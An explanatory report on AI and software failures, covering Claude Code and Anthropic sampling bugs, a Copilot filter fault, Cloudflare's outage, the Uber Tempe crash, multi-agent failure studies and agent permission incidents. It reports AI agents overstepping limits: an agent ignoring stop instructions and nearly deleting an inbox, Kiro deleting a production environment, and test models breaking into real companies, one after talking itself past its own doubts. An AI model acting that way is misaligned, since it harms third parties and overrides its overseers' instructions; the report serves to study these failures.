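A week after the outbreak, xAI reported a related problem in the newly released Grok 4. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation on his blog. Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and could give that as its answer. The search worked correctly, but it returned material based on another system's bad output, and Grok 4 had no instruction against relying on the web for information about its identity. xAI fixed this by instructing Grok 4 not to trust outside sources on that subject.

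A model can also go wrong because its software removes text it needs. The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which many users thought had become worse that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

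Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it edited a file. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to save money and time when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn of the session. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

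Another of the changes was a mistaken instruction in the system prompt. To make a wordy new model briefer, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between actions and generally no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the company released the change on 16 April. Scores then fell by 3 per cent on one of a broader set of tests, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

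The remaining change was intentional. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which the company considered acceptable, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change in April.

The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. InfoQ (2026) writes that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, though the account does not confirm all her claims.

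### Routing, rounding and the choice of words

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the infrastructure that runs its models.

The earliest error was in routing. From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs, which gave worse responses. Anthropic does not explain why those servers did worse on short inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to spread the load between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

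About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. People who program with an AI send many requests, so even a low error rate can affect a large share of them. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error. The errors were not independent, because the router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as before. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

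On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. The Chinese company Zhipu AI later dealt with garbled text and rare characters in its GLM-5 models under heavy load, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*.

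The third bug is harder to follow because one repair had masked two faults. When Claude writes, the sampling program considers only the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.99. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.095 and 0.005, the program keeps the first three, which add up to 0.995, and picks one of them at random, favouring the more probable ones. This keeps out nonsense as long as the program correctly identifies the most probable tokens.

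In December 2024 engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, set some steps to run in a more precise 32-bit format.

A simplified example shows how that can make a token disappear. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 1/512, so it rounds 0.4020 up to about 0.4023. If one step takes the rounded figure as the highest probability and another searches for a token with at least that probability, the search misses the most likely token because its unrounded probability is only 0.4020.

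The compiler worked as its makers intended. The error arose at the interface between the compiler and Anthropic's code, which relied on every step using the same precision.

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a fix for the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler. To save time, the sampling program used an operation that finds the most probable tokens approximately. Any errors should have been among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter, but with certain settings the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If the right word has a probability of 0.97 and the program drops it, the next word is chosen from alternatives with a combined probability of only 0.03.

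This bug could appear or disappear depending on which calculations ran before it, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in one small model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. It added the older Opus 3 to the affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September, after users had reported problems with that model.

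### A filter that skipped two folders

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, from using them. On 21 January 2026 customers began to report that the policy was not working. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes an advisory in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

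The bug appears to have affected only some folders, but as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out, those folders presumably hold whole threads, including received messages. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

The model could not detect that it should not have received the text, and it could still write a good summary of a confidential email. A user would have noticed the fault only by remembering the label on the original. Developers often respond to bad output by adding a filter, and the Grok account announced one against hate speech during the July outbreak. But a filter is also software, and it can fail without affecting the quality of the replies.

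### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, disrupted thousands of sites and services, including X (CyberInsider, 2025). The fault began in the data feed of a machine learning model and stopped the delivery of web pages unrelated to AI.

The model gives every request a score that shows how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. It reads a file that lists the "features", or traits of a request, on which it bases the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack. Cloudflare (2025) explains what went wrong:

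1. At 11:05 UTC engineers began to change the permissions on a database so that users could see more of the tables they already had access to.
2. The program that built the feature file asked the database for a list of columns but did not specify which part of the database it meant. It now received duplicates.
3. The software that read the file had room for 200 features. The model used about 60, so this limit had seemed generous, but the duplicates pushed the file past it.
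4. From 11:28 the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would not exceed the limit of 200, so the increase must have been larger. Engineers had set the limit so that the software could reserve memory in advance, but they had not planned for a file from their own colleagues to break the software. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers. Many of the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied also involved missing checks on incoming data.

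Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, though another company hosted it. The engineers spent time on other measures before they found the bad file and replaced it with an earlier copy. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

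Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. Any of these customers that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

### Testing a model and testing a service

An evaluation can show that a model answers well on the developer's test system, but users may reach it through a different prompt, router or sampling program. xAI said it tests each new language model by itself, then again after connecting it to Grok, before releasing changes. It did not explain why those tests missed an update that changed the instructions. At Anthropic, many staff who used Claude Code every day had a different version from the public.

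Small faults are hard to detect through testing because they barely change an average score. Suppose a model normally solves 80 per cent of test problems, and a routing error ruins every answer on 0.8 per cent of requests. The expected score drops to about 79.4 per cent. With 1,000 problems in each test, chance alone typically makes two scores differ by nearly two percentage points. Each test would need about 31,000 problems for the drop to stand out clearly, at two standard deviations. The real drop would probably be smaller, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the test requests go straight to correctly configured servers, adding more problems will not reveal a routing error.

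Anthropic concluded in 2025 that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and it promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the systems its customers use. That was sensible, but the company missed three other harmful changes the following spring. Two were in Claude Code, above the layer that had failed in 2025, and the third was a trade-off the company had knowingly accepted. It then promised to have more staff use the public version and to release risky changes gradually.

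Users noticed most of these faults before the developers understood them, but people complain about chatbots all the time, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the new reports from the usual ones. Its privacy rules protected customers but slowed the search for the cause by limiting which conversations engineers could read. xAI (2025) treats its monitoring of Grok's public posts as a form of real-world evaluation. Such monitoring can catch faults that laboratory tests miss, but only after the public has seen them. On 8 July xAI noticed the posts in the morning but did not disable Grok until after 3 p.m.

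Faults are even harder to find when they overlap. Engineers usually look for one cause, but in August 2025 the symptoms differed between models and hardware and started on different dates, so they looked like random variation. Fixing one fault can even make a system worse by exposing another, as happened when Anthropic removed a workaround that was also concealing the compiler bug. The Therac-20's interlocks similarly hid a software bug until AECL built a machine without them.

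Software errors are harder to notice in language models than in older programs, because a model's output nearly always looks reasonable. A damaged program often crashes or prints something absurd. A model that has lost part of its history or its best next word will usually still write a fluent answer, and the reader may blame the model or the question instead of the software. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the stray foreign characters lasted 8 days and the misrouting about 30. This only suggests that visible errors are caught sooner, since the routing error was also rare at first.

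Software that stops whenever something is wrong can do more harm than software that keeps running. In Cloudflare's outage, the same bad file reached two versions of its software. The version that crashed caused far more disruption, although an automated test detected the problem within about three minutes. The other version kept running and gave wrong scores without an error message, but customers who did not use the scores were unaffected. Engineers moved some services back to that version during the outage to reduce the damage. Ariane 5's guidance units also shut down after an error, as their specification required, and the shutdown destroyed the rocket.

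A safer design would raise an alarm and fall back on the last file that worked. This is fairly easy for a list with a fixed maximum length, since a program can count the entries. It is much harder for a chatbot's answer, because no simple check can distinguish a slightly worse answer from a normal one.

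## Failures between modules that each work as specified

Engineers usually divide a large system into modules that separate teams can design and test. Each team tests its module under assumptions about the others, and a false assumption can lead to an interaction failure even when every module passes its tests. The best-documented AI cases involve self-driving cars, while the evidence from groups of language models that work together is newer and messier.

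### Why safety does not carry over from the parts

A module's guarantee is conditional. The module produces a certain output as long as its input meets certain conditions, and often nobody writes all of these down. Suppose module 1 passes data to module 2, and let A stand for what a module assumes and G for what it guarantees. Separate tests can support the claims

A₁ ⇒ G₁ and A₂ ⇒ G₂

where the arrow means that if the left side is true, so is the right. To show that the combination meets a safety requirement S, engineers also need to know that the surroundings satisfy A₁, that G₁ is strong enough to make A₂ true, and that G₁ and G₂ together ensure S. A test of module 1 alone cannot show that G₁ makes A₂ true, because A₂ belongs to another team's module.

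A self-driving car might have a tracker, which keeps track of the objects around the car, and a planner, which predicts where they will go and decides when to brake. The tracker guarantees an up-to-date position and class (such as "vehicle" or "bicycle") for every object. When an object's class changes, the tracker treats it as new and restarts its history, which is defensible because the old measurements may have come from something else. The planner needs half a second of history to estimate an object's speed, and it treats the object as stationary until then. This is also defensible, because otherwise the car might brake for every newly detected signpost.

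A pedestrian starts to cross the road from 7 metres to the side of the car's path, walking at 1.4 metres per second. The car is 100 metres from the point where their paths cross and travels at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), so both will get there in 5 seconds. If her class stays the same, the planner has her speed after half a second. The car then has 90 metres left and can stop by braking gently, at about 2.2 m/s².

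If her class changes every 0.4 seconds, the planner never gets half a second of history, so it keeps predicting that she will stay where she is. This continues until she enters the car's lane, 1.8 metres from the lane's middle, after about 3.7 seconds. The car is then about 26 metres away, and even hard braking at 7 m/s² would need about 29 metres to stop it.

The tracker's team would measure how accurately it reports positions and classes, and the planner's team would probably test with recorded tracks that have complete histories, so both modules could pass. The tracker's team could fix the fault by keeping an object's history when its class changes, and the planner's team could fix it by allowing that a new object may be moving, so it is hard to say which module has the bug. The Mars Polar Lander's legs and landing software probably had a similar mismatch.

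Modules can also fail together when their specifications refer only to each other. Suppose one module must brake whenever a second reports danger, and the second must report danger whenever the first brakes. If both do nothing while a pedestrian crosses, both have met their specifications. An argument that such a system is safe has to start from something outside this loop, such as a sensor reading.

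The number of combinations grows faster than the number of modules. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n modules, or 45 for 10 modules and 1,225 for 50. Most pairs don't matter, because modules can affect each other only if they exchange data, control the same equipment or share a resource such as memory or a radio frequency. Ten modules connected in a chain, for example, have only nine direct links. But a design document lists the links somebody intended, so it can omit unintended ones. Some failures also occur only when three modules interact, and 50 modules form 19,600 groups of three.

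### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

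Uber's system dropped an object's history whenever its class changed, like the tracker in the example. It also predicted paths partly from the class. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and then reclassified her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
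|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

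The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its designers had not built it to expect that people might cross outside a crosswalk, so it would have needed a steady record of her movement to predict her path. Uber trained its operators for people crossing there and elsewhere without a crosswalk, so it knew this happened. Its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

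At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The system was meant to check the hazard during the delay while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator until the delay ended. It then planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when this could soften a collision but not prevent it. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

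The failure to predict the woman's path probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Uber's system could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have slowed the car by roughly 8 mph, so the impact would still have been severe. Uber later simulated the scene with newer software, which recognised the woman and predicted her path 4.5 seconds before the impact, when she was about 88 metres away. At that distance the car could have stopped with braking of about 2.3 m/s², a third of the level that Uber's system treated as an emergency, so the delay would not have begun.

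The car detected an object early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but it did not predict a collision until shortly before impact. This qualifies Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the car had detected the victim in time. Better recognition would have helped even with the emergency brake switched off.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. A diagram of which modules exchange data would not have shown the radar problem.

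Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its brake prevented a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

Without the Volvo brake, the design depended heavily on the operator. She had looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again 6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, including its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. A few months before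 the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

The crash was partly an interaction failure. The misclassifications could count as component failures, and the requirements did not cover people crossing mid-road. But the system reported no faults during the trip, and the dropped history, the delayed braking and the disabled Volvo brake were all as Uber intended. Those who accepted the braking delay were counting on the operator to react within a second, but nothing in the car ensured that she would.

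### Conflicts between driving features

Uber dealt with two competing braking systems by switching one off. Developers can also add an integration module, which receives commands from several features and determines what the car does. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a module's decisions were safe.

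Researchers used a driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg, with four features. One followed the car ahead at a safe distance, one obeyed traffic signs, one braked for pedestrians, and one braked for other obstacles. All four could brake and accelerate, so their commands could conflict. For example, if the car ahead speeds up just as a pedestrian steps into the road, one feature will command acceleration while another commands braking.

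A fixed order of priority can't settle every conflict. When the car ahead hurries through a traffic light that is about to turn red, whether stopping is safer depends partly on whether the car behind is too close for a sudden stop. IEE's engineers had written two versions of the rules for resolving the conflicts they knew about.

The researchers counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a safety requirement in a simulated scene and the feature responsible for it did not break it when run alone in the same scene. This excludes failures caused by one faulty feature. Each scene had a traffic sign, a level of fog, and starting positions and speeds for the car, the car ahead and a pedestrian.

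There were far too many possible scenes to try them all, so the researchers used a search algorithm that imitates breeding. It ran some scenes, kept the most promising ones, then combined and slightly altered them to make new ones. What counted as promising made a large difference. The researchers compared three criteria, running each search 20 times for 12 hours on both versions of the rules:

| What the search aimed for | Failures found, version 1 | Failures found, version 2 |
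|---|---|---|
| Running every branch of the integration module's code | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, while breaking safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, while overriding safe commands with unsafe ones | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages per search. Every search ran all the branches of the integration module, which are the alternative paths the program can take. A team that relied on branch coverage, a common measure of thorough testing, would have reported 100 per cent coverage and missed most of the failures that the best search found.

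IEE's engineers reviewed four failures that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had picked at random. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions between features, said they had not known about them, and found ways to prevent them by changing the integration rules. The result is impressive for a system with only six pairs of features. But the researchers tested early models of the software in a simulator and deliberately searched for dangerous scenes, so their counts don't show how often a car on the road would meet one.

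### Counting bugs in self-driving software

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, found very few interface bugs in developers' records, although one might expect many if interactions caused so much trouble. They studied two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu develops. They searched the titles and tags of accepted code changes up to July 2019 for words such as "fix" and "error". Two researchers then read each change separately and settled any differences, which left 499 bugs.

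The largest groups were faulty implementations of algorithms, with 139 bugs, and wrong configurations, with 136. More than half of the configuration bugs only stopped the software from compiling or installing, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. Only 11 bugs, about 2 per cent, involved the misuse of an interface. Five of these were between parts of the same system and six were with outside software.

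That figure is a poor measure of interaction failures, because the category covers coding mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order. If developers fixed a tracker that was designed to drop its history, a researcher would probably class the fix as a change to an algorithm. The study also covers only bugs that developers noticed and fixed, and people may never report a bug in a module that meets its specification.

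Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 were in the planning component, which depends on other components for information about the car's surroundings. Some of those 90 may have come from false assumptions about that input, though Garcia and colleagues did not classify them that way.

The share was very different for another driving system, so an average across these projects would mean little. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that runs on cars from many manufacturers. The largest category, at 31.48 per cent, was bugs concerning the interface with different car models. OpenPilot's developers have to connect their software to cars that other companies designed, so they have many more chances to get such an interface wrong.

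### Retraining one model disturbs others

Modules that learn from data can come to depend on each other without anyone deciding that they should. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this problem entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". Within one model, changing a single input can alter the weights that training assigns to all the others. The effect also spreads between models when one uses another's output.

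Suppose one model estimates the distance to the car ahead and usually overestimates it by 2 metres. A second model, which decides when to brake, learned from those estimates, so it brakes as if the car ahead were 2 metres closer than reported. Together they work well. Then a team retrains the distance model to remove its error. The braking model still corrects for that error, so the car now brakes too early. If the distance model had originally underestimated the distance, retraining it would make the car brake too late.

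The distance model now does better on all its own tests, but the car performs worse because the braking model depended on a particular error in the distances. No programmer wrote this dependence down, and the braking model's developers may not know about it. In a conventional program, a reviewer could at least find the line of code that subtracts 2 metres to correct the error.

Sculley and colleagues also warned that other teams may use a model's output without telling its owners, who then don't know whom to warn before retraining it. A model's output can also affect the model itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, notes that a model's predictions can shift the data that come afterwards. For example, if a car brakes early and other drivers respond by overtaking it, its next set of training data will contain more overtaking.

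Developers can reduce the risk by testing connected models together and releasing them as one version. This slows updates, which gives teams a reason to release their own improvements separately.

### Teams of language models

Some developers combine several language models into a team of agents. One agent might plan a program, another write it and a third check it. The agents usually communicate in ordinary text, which is flexible but makes the assumptions at each interface hard to see or test.

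A widely used classification of how such teams fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). An early version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, covered 150 tasks in five frameworks (software for building such teams). Experts read the results and identified 14 kinds of failure. The dataset later grew to 1,642 traces, which are records of complete runs, from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. The classification, known as MAST, has three categories:

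- System design issues, such as an agent that disobeys its instructions, repeats steps or loses the history of the conversation.
- Inter-agent misalignment, such as an agent that withholds information or ignores what another agent has told it. "Misalignment" here means poor coordination, not unintended aims.
- Task verification failures, in which the team stops too early or does not check its result properly.

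Only the coordination failures clearly concern what happens between modules. An agent that disobeys its instructions is closer to a component failure.

The frequency of each category is less certain. *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages have changed between revisions of the study. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents 32.3 per cent for inter-agent misalignment as a result for its own agents, but the figure may repeat a published MAST share. The estimate of roughly a third therefore lacks independent confirmation.

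The labels are also uncertain. Cemri and colleagues had a language model do much of the labelling and compared its labels with those of experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model was 94 per cent accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted failures into four categories adapted from MAST. Their agreement on each failure's main category had a kappa of 0.62, and all three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74 per cent of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step was faulty, because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task.

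Counts of failures are probably too low as well. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to search 1,048 of the MAST traces and 780 others for faults during a run. Two people who checked 45 of the traces found 21 faults that the model had missed. Only five of those 21 were found by both people independently, so a third reader might well have found others. One reason these faults are easy to miss, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), is that a team of agents often finishes a failed run without producing any error message.

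*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) suggests that MAST covers only part of the problem. It draws on failures reported in research papers and on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. By its own mapping, 63 per cent of the GitHub cases and 67 per cent of those from the literature belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. MAST is based on observations of agents attempting tasks, while GitHub also records what goes wrong when people build and maintain the software around the agents. The paper acknowledges that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

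MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace and a common goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information. Three MAST failures, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not occur among such agents, but other failures occur that MAST does not include. Passing on a fact may help one agent's owner and betray another's, so whether an agent failed depends on whose interests count.

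### Which failures better models would remove

Cemri and colleagues thought that better models would not be enough to prevent these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison of a team of agents to an organisation of capable people that fails because its structure is flawed. They tried clearer roles and better coordination between agents, but these did not solve the problem either. Many of their traces came from older models, such as GPT-4o, and these studies do not measure which failures have since disappeared, so any judgement about which ones remain has to rest partly on how each failure arises.

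Better models should remove many failures in which an agent does its own task wrong. *MASLab* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a fairly small model had to list a team's members in a fixed format. Format errors caused 53 and 57 per cent of the team's incorrect results on two sets of test questions, so the team often failed before answering the question. A more capable model is much more likely to follow the format, and software can automatically reject a badly formatted list.

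Failures can also come from a missing check. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents received thin evidence, did not check whether it had any substance, and gave a confident answer. Each agent may have done a reasonable job with what it received. *AgentAsk* (2025), whose annotators reviewed 824 logs message by message, found that one such error can spread through a whole team.

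Adding a stronger model can create new coordination failures. In the programming experiments in *Ask Your Advisor*, agents could consult a stronger model, but they often ignored its advice when they had not chosen to ask for it themselves. Failures to verify the work also remained common in every version.

But language models have one advantage over the modules in Uber's car. When a conventional planner receives an object with no history, it can only follow its rule for such objects, while a language model can detect that its evidence seems weak and check where it came from. Better models may therefore catch some false assumptions that nobody wrote down, but only when the text gives some sign that something is missing. If another agent's summary looks complete but leaves out a crucial fact, the agent that receives it can't detect the omission.

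## AI agents with excessive permissions or faulty isolation

An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only when somebody acts on it. An agent's permissions determine which files, accounts and systems it may use, and its isolation determines what it can reach at all, for example whether its computer can connect to the internet. People set both in ordinary configuration, which can contain bugs like any other software. An agent can damage only what these settings leave open or what it can reach by exploiting flaws in them.

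An instruction is a weaker limit than a permission, because a model can misread or ignore it. Futurism reported that Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, gave an experimental agent control of her computer, and it nearly wiped her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. An agent with read-only access to her email could not have deleted any messages.

### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

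In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they spend on cloud computing went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

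Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it.

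The two accounts are compatible. Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that the permissions were too broad. They differ on whether to call the deletion or the permissions the cause. Amazon added that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, so somebody had presumably either changed that setting or approved the deletion.

Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Even if there were two outages, they would be weak evidence that agents make more mistakes than people. Amazon reportedly wanted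 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for programming at least once a week, and with so many users, some outages would involve an AI tool by chance.

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and added staff training. A second reviewer is a standard remedy for human mistakes, and Knight Capital's faulty installation went ahead partly because no second person reviewed it. The new safeguards are therefore compatible with the claim of simple user error, though The Decoder thinks they fit it poorly. The Stack makes the better criticism that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access to production.

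### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an agent at Meta caused a security incident without changing any system itself. According to Futurism, an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

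A Meta spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident. But posting the answer was also an action, and the engineer who had prompted the agent had not approved it. It is unclear whether Meta had set up the agent to ask for approval before posting.

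The relevant permissions were those of the employee who trusted the agent's answer, so restricting the agent's own access to data would have made no difference. Requiring approval before the agent posted the answer might have helped, but only if the engineer had noticed the mistake.

### Security tests with an open internet connection

Developers test whether a new model can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Developers often switch off the filters and monitoring they use for customers so that they can measure everything the model can do, which means the test is safe only if its isolation works.

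In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests used environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

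Three models were involved, each in a different exercise:

- **Claude Opus 4.7.** Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It extracted passwords and similar credentials, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
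- **Claude Mythos 5.** This model published a malicious software package in a public registry, which it took to be part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.
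- **An internal research model.** When it could not reach its fictional target, this model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It saw no evidence that any of the models pursued a goal of its own. This account is persuasive for the research model, which stopped when it understood the situation, but more doubtful for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that some models carried on after recognising a real system because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. It also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than was ideal, whatever the model believed. At the time, Anthropic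 was discussing an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

On 5 August Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a test with Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular attributed the incident to the same fault as in Anthropic's tests, and it had also run the environment in a separate incident that OpenAI reported on 4 August. Several developers had relied on the same contractor for isolation, so a mistake there could affect all of them, much as the two Ariane 5 guidance units shared a weakness.

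Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests and will not restore access until it has a new way to contain them.

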